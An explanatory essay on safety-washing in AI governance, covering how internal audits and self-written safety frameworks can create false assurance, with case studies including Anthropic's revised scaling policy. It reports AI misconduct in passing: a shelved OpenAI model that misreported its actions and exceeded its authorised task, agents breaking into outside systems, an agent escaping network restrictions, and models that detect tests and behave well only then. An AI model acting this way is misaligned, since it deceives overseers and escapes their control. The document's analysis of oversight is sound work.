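# Safety-washing in corporate AI governance: how internal audits can create false assurance

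## What an AI audit is and when it becomes safety-washing

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system or the company that builds it. A qualified examiner compares records, technology and public claims with stated criteria and reports the result. Safety-washing means presenting an activity as proof of safety when it does little to reduce or measure risk. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside because both produce a document and give the impression that somebody has checked.

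The difficulty is acute in AI because the companies do most of the checking themselves. A developer of frontier models (general-purpose models no more than about a year behind the best available) tests its own product, judges the results against rules it wrote, and tells the public what it found. Outsiders sometimes learn something about risk from this, but sometimes they are only reassured.

### What happens before a release

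Practice varies between companies, but the sequence is roughly the same. Staff first run evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. For example, they might test whether the model can find and exploit flaws in software, or whether it deceives users when it has something to gain. Many evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. Companies also use red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model fail, for instance by coaxing it into giving instructions that its developers trained it to refuse. Red-teamers don't work from a fixed list of questions, so the results depend a good deal on their skill and how long they have.

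Managers then compare the results with the company's safety framework, its own published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A threshold usually describes a dangerous capability, such as giving substantial help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon. If the model crosses it, the framework may call for stronger safeguards, restricted access or a delay. The company makes its decision and publishes a system card, a report on the model's properties and risks.

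In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) surveyed this practice as it stood in December 2025 and found the cards uneven. Some mentioned outside testers without naming them, and the cards often left out details of method. Most outside testers had the same access as the public, and the few with more worked under confidential contracts that each company negotiated separately. The paper argues for a new auditing profession, and some of its authors work for organisations that might supply the auditors, but readers can check its description against the cards themselves.

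Even when outsiders take part, the company generally picks the tests, sets the thresholds, interprets the scores and writes the report. The report can still be accurate, but to judge how far to rely on it, readers need to know who checked what, and against which standard.

### Review, internal audit and external audit

Companies and commentators use "audit", "assessment", "evaluation" and "review" more or less interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion. An evaluation is a single test or set of tests, whoever runs it. Internal review is any safety assessment a company makes of its own models or practices, which covers nearly everything in the sequence above.

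Internal audit is done by a unit inside the company that is separate from the people who build and test the models. The unit checks their work and reports to the board. A red team that reports to the head of the model programme is therefore doing internal review, not internal audit. An internal audit of the red team's work might examine whether the team had enough time, whether its findings reached the people deciding on the release, and whether anyone left out inconvenient findings.

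An external audit is an assessment by a body outside the company, against stated criteria, with access to non-public information. An academic who tests a public chatbot does not meet this definition, because they see only what any customer sees. A consultant's review with full access also falls short if it has no stated criteria, because nothing defines what would count as failing.

The literature also classifies audits by the auditor's relationship to the company. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a 2022 field survey by Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues, calls an audit first-party if an internal team conducts it, second-party if a hired contractor does, and third-party if the auditor has no contract with the company. Its first-party auditors include teams within the engineering departments of large technology companies, whose work an accountant would hesitate to call internal audit. Brundage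 and colleagues use "third-party" differently. The auditors they want would work under agreed terms of engagement, because otherwise they could not see confidential material, and that seems to make them second-party auditors under the 2022 definitions.

In accounting, an audit has a fairly exact meaning. In the United States, the independent Financial Accounting Standards Board writes the rules for company accounts, and the securities regulator recognises those rules as authoritative. A firm that did not prepare the accounts examines them. If it misses a misstatement, it can face legal liability to regulators and to outsiders who relied on its opinion. In most of what AI companies call review, by contrast, the examiners are colleagues of the people they examine, the company chose the criteria, and no outsider has a claim against the examiners if they get it wrong.

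Goodman and Trehu's *AI Audit Washing and Accountability* (2022) calls the expectation that algorithmic audits will function like financial ones "fanciful at this stage". The German Marshall Fund's policy-paper version, *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, describes how long financial auditing took to develop. English law first required company audits in the mid-nineteenth century, to protect shareholders from directors. Auditors then had no profession, uniform standards or set training. American accountants began to organise around 1900. Congress made audited statements compulsory for public companies only after the crash of 1929, and created a body to oversee auditors only in 2002, after the Enron fraud.

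AI auditing is still early in such a history. Meredith Whittaker, then faculty director of the AI Now Institute, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that it "isn't really a thing at this point". More than three years later, Brundage and colleagues wrote that frontier AI auditing as they define it does not yet exist. They do identify a few early approaches to it, including one in which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed a risk report by the AI company Anthropic. They also caution that even in finance, the public tends to believe a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less.

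### From greenwashing to safety-washing

Critics adapted the term "safety-washing" from "greenwashing", a word from environmental campaigning. Jay Westerveld coined "greenwashing" to criticize hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels for the planet's sake and saved on laundry. The towel notices probably did some good, but he objected to hotels taking credit for environmental concern when their real objective was often profit.

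The term "ethics washing" extended the charge to ethical credentials. By 2019 the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt had counted at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical frameworks for AI, but research from the period found that such high-level guidelines had not changed how software engineers behaved. A technology company could therefore gain a reputation for ethics through cosmetic steps.

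Audit-washing is harder to spot because audits are supposed to remedy empty promises. In the German Marshall Fund paper, Goodman and Trehu use the term for cases where an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, lets a firm claim compliance with norms and laws while its practices remain problematic or even illegal. They argue that such an audit is at best meaningless, and at worst deflects attention from the harms it was meant to reduce or excuses them.

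They cite Meta's assessment of Facebook's part in the atrocities in Myanmar as a case of a firm reviewing itself without clear standards, and report that critics thought it closer to ethics washing than to anything substantive. Their Google example suggests that an outside assessor is not enough if the company sets the standard. When the US Federal Trade Commission settles a privacy case, it often requires the company to obtain an outside assessment of its privacy programme, which the assessor measures against the company's own goals. Google submitted an assessment that suggested perfect compliance. In the same period, it lost several court rulings over its services, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law.

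HireVue, which sells AI tools for screening job applicants, advertised that its product had passed a civil rights audit by a contractor. Critics questioned the auditor's independence and the audit's scope. According to Costanza-Chock and colleagues, HireVue was also accused of misrepresenting the findings while keeping the report behind a non-disclosure agreement, which left readers of the advertisement with no practical way to find out what the audit had tested.

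Facebook's civil rights audit of 2020 is harder to classify, because the auditors did their job. Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a civil rights lawyer, spent two years on it and published 89 pages of severe criticism. But they had no predetermined standard to apply, and nothing obliged the company to act. Its chief operating officer promised to adopt more of the proposals, but not all. Goodman and Trehu credit the auditors with independence but still see a risk of audit-washing. That stretches the term somewhat, since the public did learn of serious failings, but the audit gave no grounds for confidence that Facebook would correct them.

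The term "safety-washing" entered the AI debate on 1 July 2022 with *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. Scholl (2022) proposed it as a counterpart to greenwashing, arguing that as money and attention flowed into AI safety, more people would have reason to make their projects look safer than they were. The term first concerned public image, covering, for example, a company that features its safety team in publicity but gives the team little power. It has since been applied to auditing as well. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) warn that internal auditing can easily turn into safety-washing.

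*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a second sense, which concerns measurement: passing off gains in general capability as progress on safety. Suppose a larger model scores better on a "safety" benchmark simply because it is better at answering questions. A company that reports the improvement as a safety advance may be quoting an accurate number and still mislead its readers. Critics who make the accusation should say which kind of safety-washing they mean, since the first can happen without any test and the second can occur in a laboratory with no interest in publicity.

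### False assurance without deceit

Assurance is justified confidence in a claim, based on evidence that someone has checked. False assurance is confidence that the evidence does not justify. People often produce it in good faith, although the word "washing" suggests that someone is to blame.

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) studied four major accidents in older industries and the safety work that preceded them. They coined "probative blindness" for an activity that gives people more confidence in safety than is justified by what it reveals about real problems. The term applies to a particular exercise, done by particular people at a particular time, because a method that works well in one setting may find nothing in another.

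Putting effort into safety does not protect an organisation from false assurance. Drawing on earlier research into the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, Rae and Alexander note that NASA readily spent heavily on identifying and managing safety issues, but its people were very reluctant to believe that there were real safety problems. Such an organisation can do more and more safety work while its beliefs become less accurate. They also describe skilled engineers enthusiastically doing things that increase the risk of harm.

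They infer what a person believed from that person's actions by assuming the person acted reasonably, so they exclude wilful negligence from the start. Their cases therefore establish that honest people can create false assurance, but not how often dishonesty is to blame instead. They also chose accidents whose records already featured mistaken beliefs about safety, so the cases can't be used to estimate how common the problem is.

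The same thing could happen at an AI company. A team runs its usual tests on a new model, the model does well and everyone relaxes, although none of the tests covered the behaviour that later causes harm. Nobody has lied, and the system card might be accurate in every sentence, but it could still leave readers more confident than they should be. Finding the fault requires looking at what the tests could have detected rather than at the testers' motives, which are of little help.

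### What a pass is worth

Rae and Alexander observe that regulators typically assume an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger if there had been any. That assumption needs checking each time, because a pass is informative only if an unsafe system would pass less often than a safe one.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect:

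P(unsafe | pass) = P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) ÷ [P(unsafe) × P(pass | unsafe) + P(safe) × P(pass | safe)]

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a system is unsafe given that it passed. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 AI systems are unsafe, and a check passes 95% of the safe systems and 20% of the unsafe ones. Then 855 safe systems and 20 unsafe ones pass, so the chance that a passing system is unsafe is 20 in 875, or about 2.3%. The check is useful because it cuts the risk from 10% to about 2.3%, but that may still be far too high if the danger is grave enough.

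If every system passes, all 100 unsafe systems are among the 1,000 that get through, and the chance that a system that passed is unsafe stays at 10%. The company has done the work and published the result, but its readers know no more about the risk than they did before. This is what Manheim and colleagues mean when they insist that an audit must allow for failure.

An audit can fail some systems without separating safe systems from unsafe ones. If a check passes 95% of safe systems and 95% of unsafe ones, it rejects 50 systems out of 1,000 and looks reasonably strict, but a system that passes still has a 10% chance of being unsafe. The Netherlands Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms against a published framework and found that only three complied, according to the German Marshall Fund paper. This is good evidence that an algorithm could fail the audit, but the number of failures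 does not show whether the six that failed were more dangerous than the three that passed.

The formula should use the pass rates of the whole procedure, including whatever happens after a bad result. Suppose developers respond to a failure by training the model until it passes that particular test, which raises the pass rate of unsafe systems from 20% to 80% without making them any safer. With the other invented numbers unchanged, a pass now lowers the chance that a system is unsafe only from 10% to about 8.6%. A reader who sees only the final score will mistake it for the stronger evidence that a first-attempt pass would give.

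Nobody knows these rates for frontier models. Experts disagree about which models count as unsafe, and nobody wants the worst outcomes to happen often enough to compile statistics. The condition is still usable without numbers, because a reader of a system card can ask how a dangerous model would have fared on the same tests, run by the same people under the same deadline, and whether anything in the card supports an answer.

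A check can fail this condition and still be worth running. If red-teamers find a flaw and engineers fix it, the model is safer, even if the company would have announced a pass anyway. Rae and Alexander distinguish a check's direct effect on the system from its effect on what people believe, because direct improvements are valuable whether or not they persuade anyone.

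## The case for reviewing safety inside the company

The first argument for internal review is that a company's own employees are usually best placed to find its model's faults before release and get them fixed.

Outside auditors usually have no more access than the public, so they can't see the training data or the intermediate versions of the model, which companies often protect as trade secrets. They also tend to arrive after release, when the system may already have hurt someone. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) argues that employees can avoid both problems, because they can follow a system through its development and recommend abandoning it before launch. Eight of the paper's nine authors worked at Google, so they knew product development firsthand, but they were also recommending a job that people like them would do.

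The need for secrecy is a stronger reason to review safety internally for frontier models than it was for most products of 2020. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the model. Detailed descriptions of a company's safeguards can also help an attacker get around them. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, point out that employees can examine such material within the company's existing security, whereas an outside firm can do so only if the company shares its secrets more widely.

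### An audit in five stages

Raji and colleagues call their procedure SMACTR, after its stages of scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. A dedicated team of employees carries it out while the product is still in development. Because there is no universal standard, the team measures the product against the company's own published AI principles. The paper uses the example of an imaginary consultancy with two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool for child abuse screening.

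In the scoping stage, the auditors work from the product team's requirements document and a statement of the principles the team means to follow, and hardly touch the software. They look at comparable systems elsewhere, then write an ethical review of the intended use and a social impact assessment of whom the system might harm and how badly. The harm from a faulty smile detector is mostly annoyance or exclusion, but a faulty screening tool could break up a family or leave a child in danger.

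Mapping means finding out who built the system and how. The auditors draw up a map of the people involved, a contact list, a chart of the development process and an overview of the engineering. They read whatever design history exists, interview staff and write up what they learn, because decisions that each looked sensible to the team that made them can combine into a failure. They then begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a standard method in safety engineering for listing the ways a design could fail and deciding which matter most. For the photo booth, the list includes the possibility that the software could fail to recognise the expressions of customers with autism or customers from cultures with different habits of smiling.

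During artifact collection, the auditors work through a checklist of documents that should already exist. These include a model card, which records a model's construction, intended uses and performance for different groups of people, and a datasheet, which records where a dataset came from. If a document is missing, the auditors can sometimes make the product team write it, or they write it themselves. The imaginary smile detector uses a real collection of celebrity photographs, and the auditors learn from its datasheet that nearly four in five of the people pictured are 45 or younger.

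The auditors wait until the testing stage to feed the system inputs designed to trigger the failures on their list. They record the results and then rate each risk as high, medium or low by combining its likelihood with its severity. They find that the smile detector works less well for some underrepresented groups, which conflicts with the consultancy's principle of fairness.

In the reflection stage, the auditors compare the results with the principles. They complete the risk analysis, agree with the engineers on a plan for repairs and write a summary report. They also put the full record of the audit into a design history file, an idea from the medical device industry, so that a later reader can reconstruct the key decisions. The photo booth might go ahead after the engineers retrain it on more varied photographs and add an on-screen prompt that asks customers for permission, while the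 screening project may stall or end.

No real company had to give up revenue in this example, so it doesn't show whether one would cancel a lucrative project. The procedure also doesn't define what counts as good enough. If the software works less well for one group than for another, somebody has to decide how large a gap is tolerable, and Raji and colleagues suggest only that AI ethics might one day develop thresholds like those of safety engineering. The documentation is probably the most useful part. Even if managers ignore the findings, it records what the company knew before launch, and an outside auditor could use it later if the company agreed to share it.

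### Reporting to the board

A SMACTR audit examines one product, and the auditors present their findings to the company's leadership and the product team. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, argues for a permanent unit like those already common in listed companies and especially in finance. Such a unit examines how the company manages risk as a whole and does not answer to senior management.

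Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains where internal audit fits using the Three Lines Model, a common way to divide up risk management. The first line provides the product and is responsible for managing its risks. The second line supplies expertise and also monitors and challenges the first. A safety team that runs evaluations would often belong in the second line. Internal audit is the third line, and it usually reports to the board through its audit committee.

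The audit unit's line to the board matters because non-executive directors work part-time and otherwise depend on senior executives for information. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk and can replace those executives, but they may tell the directors what they want to hear. If the audit unit reported to the head of research, its criticism of a release would pass through the person who wanted the release. With a separate line, the chief risk officer describes the risks to the board, and the head of internal audit tells the directors how far to trust that description. The unit could also try to tell them how easily a dangerous model would have passed the company's tests.

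Schuett lists several ways a developer's evaluations might mislead its board. The company may never have tested for the relevant capability, or its laboratory results may not hold in ordinary use. The people who run tests during training are often the people building the model, who have reasons to play down a worrying result. Most tests also record only behaviour, so a model that can recognise a test could behave well until the test ended. Auditors could question the choice of tests and sit in when staff discuss the results. With enough technical skill, they could look for deception themselves.

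Internal auditors could also check whether the company follows its own safety framework. The frameworks Schuett examined committed developers to pause if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause is extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate. Auditors who read the documents and interview staff might notice if people had completed the paperwork without properly assessing the safeguards.

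The unit could also help whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, and whose manager has threatened dismissal, could go to somebody outside the chain of command without sending sensitive details outside the company. Schuett's cautionary example about boards is OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Its directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and reportedly felt he had withheld important information. Schuett does not claim that an audit unit would have changed anything, and the public facts would hardly support that claim.

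Internal audit has considerable drawbacks. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks an audit could have added weeks or months. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence supposedly independent auditors. Few people know both AI and auditing. The favourable evidence comes from other industries, where studies associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention. Fraud is much better understood than the problem of a model that deceives its testers. None of the frontier developers seemed to have an internal audit unit when Schuett wrote, so nobody could study one. He expects most of the publicity benefits to go to the first company that sets one up, and he acknowledges the worry that being seen to be audited may matter more than the audit's substance.

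### Designing the unit

Schuett left open how a company should build the unit. Gomez and colleagues take up that question because the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a company to assign responsibility for assessing its management of systemic risk and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body. Many frontier developers have committed to the code, under which the company still decides who does the assessing. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that gave the job to internal audit would have to decide what to audit, whom to employ, how often to audit, and what to let the auditors see.

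Auditors can examine the models, the systems around them or the way the company makes decisions. Auditing a model gives the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but it needs scarce specialists and can delay a release, and its findings go out of date quickly as people find new ways past the safeguards. Auditors can use established computer security methods to examine the surrounding systems, such as access controls and monitoring. They can judge whether staff would catch an attempt at misuse, but not how often attempts would get past the model's own defences. Auditing governance is the cheapest option and its findings last longest, but a company with impressive committees can still have poor defences. The credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies in 2017, but attackers still got in through known vulnerabilities it had not patched. Covering all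 three levels leaves the fewest gaps but costs the most.

When a company decides who will staff its audits, it has to weigh independence against security. Employees know the systems and can work inside the company's defences, but outsiders may dismiss their findings as "marking one's own homework". An engineer who moves into the audit unit may also have to check controls that he or she recently designed. An outside firm looks more independent and can start sooner, but it knows less about how the company works in practice and may hope to sell it consulting services. Gomez and colleagues lean towards a mixture, with an internal head of audit who keeps control and brings in specialists. The company can then reserve the most sensitive material for its own staff, but this arrangement requires more coordination and may cause confusion over who is responsible for a finding.

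An annual audit is the professional norm for high-risk areas. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear roughly every 110 days, so three would come out between annual audits. Quarterly audits would keep the findings more current but take engineers and safety staff away from their work. After an unexpected incident, auditors can complete a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Automated checks can run continuously on areas such as access controls, but they are expensive to build and also need to be audited. The paper recommends annual audits for stable structures, with more frequent or automated checks where the risks change fastest.

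Auditors' conclusions depend on what they are allowed to see. A company can share organisation charts and board minutes fairly safely, but auditors can learn only the company's intentions from them. Written procedures explain how controls should work, but auditors need interviews and incident records to find out whether staff follow them. According to Gomez and colleagues, audits concerning the Boeing 737 MAX found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures. Auditing a model itself may require logs, test results or even the weights, and a leak of these would do the most damage. Companies can reduce this risk by restricting access. OpenAI, for example, gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, temporary and rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of two models. If a company can't arrange even restricted access, Gomez and colleagues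 want its auditors to state openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

They reason from professional standards and experience in other industries, not from trials at AI companies, so their ratings of cost and disruption are informed guesses.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

The clearest recent case of internal review restraining a company is OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for launch in October 2026. OpenAI said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour in Astra than in its predecessor. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

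Digital Trends reported in *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* that the model had otherwise improved. It was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing them. Jain told the Journal that it was difficult to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. A customer who tried the model for an afternoon might have noticed only its persistence and liked it.

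OpenAI gave up a planned launch a day before its annual developer conference. A company has little reason to invent a failure of its own product, so the announcement is more credible than a routine report that a model passed. It also indicates that a model can fail OpenAI's review. However, the press accounts describe the work of OpenAI's own researchers and safety staff, so they support internal review broadly but provide little evidence about a separate audit unit.

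Outsiders can confirm little of this. They can see whether the model goes on sale, but they can't check the explanation a named executive gave. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, in The Free Press Journal, notes that the Journal's report did not name them. Without the names, the scores and the pass mark, outsiders can't tell how bad the results were, or whether a written rule or the managers' judgement decided the outcome. They also can't rule out other motives. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny that month after its agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and a public act of caution had some value to the company.

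Outside testing provides some indirect evidence for the reported fault. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that GPT-6.1 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. But the institute tested a different model, and one that OpenAI did release.

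OpenAI planned to investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model. A pass by a later version will be stronger evidence of improvement if the engineers have not trained it on the tests its predecessor failed.

Reviewers inside the company can respond to problems during training. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to work offline got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. An auditor who sees models only at release could not have intervened.

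The public knows about both decisions because OpenAI spoke about them. Outsiders cannot count how many times a company went ahead after its tests raised a concern, so the two cases show that internal review sometimes works, but not how often.

### Responsibility with the maker

Some people favour internal review because they believe whoever makes a product should answer for it. Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, took this view in a New York Times podcast of 23 September 2026. "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product," he told the journalist Ezra Klein, according to Dina (2026) in *'Don't ship the product'*. Huang said AI labs must test their own models and release them only when satisfied they are safe, CNA reported in *AI firms should not get regulatory waivers, Nvidia CEO says on podcast*. He opposed any relief from antitrust or product liability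 law. Earlier that month he had said no new laws were needed and companies should set their own pace, Business Today reported in *‘If you’re not confident... don’t release it’*.

This argument depends heavily on liability. A company that may have to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to test honestly even if nobody checks its tests, and Huang added that criminal liability was possible too. But a court can hold the company liable only if somebody can trace the harm to its product, and damages help only if the company can afford to pay them. The most serious harms that safety frameworks cover might meet neither condition.

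Klein raised another objection, citing a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI labs said that competition put each company under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Huang replied that nobody was pushing the labs to release untested products. He may be right, but a company in a hurry can test a product thoroughly and still interpret a doubtful result generously. His own figures also give some reason for concern. He told Klein that Nvidia puts about 80% of its effort into verification, while most labs put 80% into capability. He expected the balance to flip and said that the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold, which would presumably benefit Nvidia because it sells the chips.

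In October Huang said that Nvidia would stop supplying a developer of unsafe AI after discussing the matter with that developer. He added that Nvidia could judge what others did with its technology only to a limited extent, according to Mint's *Will NVIDIA supply chips to develop unsafe AI?*. In practice that leaves most of the judgement to the developer.

### What the advocates concede

Dina reports that Huang also backed third-party safety auditors in the same interview with Klein, so even he does not ask the public to rely on the labs alone.

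Researchers who favour internal audit are more explicit about its limits. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and warn that an audit can become reputation management. They credit internal auditing with controlling risk in industries such as aviation and pharmaceuticals, where it is part of a wider system of required checks. Schuett recommends using external auditors as well, because managers can capture internal ones. He also expects regulation to become necessary eventually, since developers should not be able to "grade their own homework".

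Gomez and colleagues accept that internal assurance may lack legitimacy without a visible outside review. They cite Anthropic, which paired its internal analysis of sabotage risk (the danger that a model might work against its developer) with an outside review by METR. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence, so readers still had to take the company's word for part of the case.

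## The case that internal review creates false assurance

Manheim and colleagues regard dependence on the company's word as a central weakness of internal review. In the abstract of the 2025 journal version of their paper, they warn that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing", though in the body they limit this warning to auditing "without broad input" on which concerns it should cover. In the 2024 preprint, they had opposed Raji and colleagues' call for internal audit. By 2025, they credited internal audit with several advantages and ideally wanted it combined with external audit, with both following independent reporting standards and reporting outside the company. A unit that reports only to the board, as Schuett proposes, would probably not satisfy them.

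Much of their argument is by analogy. They write that it would be farcical for a business to refuse an outside audit of its accounts because its own staff had checked them, and no more acceptable for it to set its own accounting standards. They also point to chocolate production and mining, where they think audits have often served reputation more than substance. They collected no data on how often internal review of AI misleads anyone, but they describe several ways it could, most of which readers can check using company documents and some arithmetic. Much of the criticism concerns developers' own testing and red-teaming, so it applies more to internal review in general than to a separate audit unit.

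### Rules the company can rewrite

A company that writes its own standard can make it lenient from the start, or relax it later when compliance becomes expensive. Outsiders can document later changes more easily because they can compare the old text with the new. Anthropic is a prominent example.

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It committed the company to pausing development and deployment if a model was about to cross a threshold and the required safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. According to Firstpost, the company told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

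In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) explained more fully that the thresholds were much vaguer than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that it supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but they had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It added that one company might find it impossible to build the safeguards needed at higher levels, citing a report by RAND, a research organisation, which judged the strictest security standard for model weights "currently not possible".

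Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The argument is serious, but any company in a race can make it, including one that simply prefers not to stop.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic promised to delay a "highly capable" model in only two situations. In the first, it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and the promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for having contained the catastrophic risk, and Anthropic will delay until it matches them. Anthropic itself judges whether either situation exists. Its chief executive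 and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if the decision depends heavily on comparing its risks with those other developers create.

Anthropic replaced the old commitment with a promise to publish a report on its overall risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals that it calls public but not binding. An outside reviewer must examine a risk report only if it covers a highly capable model and someone in Anthropic's leadership judges that the public version omits too much for readers to assess its conclusions. None of the company's models met that condition when the policy came out. About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether the outcomes were good. Anthropic had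 issued four more versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* by 8 July.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that the original pledge was never as firm as it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in an extreme emergency, and the second version of the policy widened the exception to cover cases where competitors lacked equivalent safeguards. Many people still took the pledge to be binding, and Anthropic did not correct them, which left those who relied on it with false assurance.

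Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came round to it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. They also point out that Anthropic's wish to avoid a pause gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic may now describe its risks more candidly because it has less to lose by doing so, but it is also freer to release a dangerous model, which Williams and Freund think has become more likely. They also think the new reports still rely largely on the company's own account. The blogger thezvi was harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic had basically replaced hard commitments with arguments that the company itself finds reasonable.

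Anthropic credits the old policy with pushing it to develop better filters against chemical and biological misuse, and version 3.0 kept the existing protections. But Anthropic met the requirements for those protections at what it called reasonable cost. It withdrew the pledge that might have become very expensive, and says it did so before the situation it feared had arisen. This supports Manheim and colleagues' objection to self-written standards, although Anthropic announced the change openly.

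Other companies have also retreated from safety pledges. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine developers on evidence collected up to 3 June. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as danger approached, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. They called this a "moving goalpost" and said it had undermined safety frameworks across the board. Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute, a non-profit, has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of the reviewers share its concerns.

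Mistral, the French developer that came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, which customers can download and modify, because those customers decide how to deploy the models and can add their own safety controls. It added that open, independently scrutinised models are a check on a handful of companies privately deciding what is safe for everyone else. But AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA* points out that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which also publish many open-weight models, all ranked above Mistral. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, told AFP that Mistral had not answered the institute's questionnaire, while Mistral said it complied with the EU's AI law.

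The objection may explain part of the gap between these four companies and the leaders, since none of the four scored above a D-. It doesn't readily explain why Mistral finished behind the other three. It also doesn't affect the finding about pledges, because Mistral isn't among the companies the reviewers said had retreated.

### What the company decides to test

A company can keep its rules unchanged and still create false assurance by testing for the wrong things. In *Teaching Parrots to See Red*, Shieh and Monroe-White (2025) reviewed ten "self-audits" published by four leading developers (five by Anthropic, two each by Google and Meta, and one by OpenAI). They define a self-audit as a set of evaluations carried out as part of a release. The audits included 23 evaluations of social bias and discrimination, and the researchers compared what each one measured with the ways people use the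 products. Fourteen of the 23 used public benchmarks.

In 17 of the 23, the test to some extent assumed a hostile user, tried to provoke a biased answer, or started from openly harmful material such as hate speech. Most people who use a chatbot have no such intentions, but it can still treat them unfairly. One question that Google used describes two pupils, Nancy and Donald, who stay behind after a maths class, and asks which of them is bad at maths. The right answer is "unknown". Earlier research by Shieh and colleagues instead used an ordinary request for a story about a star student who helps a struggling one. In one story, John was the star and Maria, who had recently moved from Mexico, was struggling. One story proves little, but if a model repeatedly gives Latin American names to the struggling pupils, the pattern may harm children who use it at school, and a test that scores one answer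 at a time will miss it.

Developers also relied on other companies' AI to measure harm. Meta used toxic sentences generated by GPT-3, an OpenAI model, while Anthropic used conversations labelled with OpenAI's moderation software and OpenAI used a Google tool. A blind spot or bias in one company's software can therefore affect another company's safety report. Other researchers found, for example, that such tools flagged people's accounts of racism they had experienced as toxic. Human testers don't always solve the problem. In one red-teaming exercise, each tester decided what counted as "harmful" because the organisers declined to define it, so the results depended on who the testers were.

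The study has considerable limits. Shieh and Monroe-White used published documents, so they would have missed any test that a company kept private. They looked at bias, not weapons or cyberattacks, and the reports they read describe models from 2023 and 2024. Some of their counterexamples come from their own earlier work, and others, including one from a 2018 book about automated decisions, don't involve the models in question. They also had no matching set of external audits, so they can't show that outsiders would have chosen better tests. Their count does support the narrower conclusion that a good result on these evaluations gave a teacher little reason to trust a model in class. Yet Shieh and Monroe-White report that companies based broad claims of safety partly on such results.

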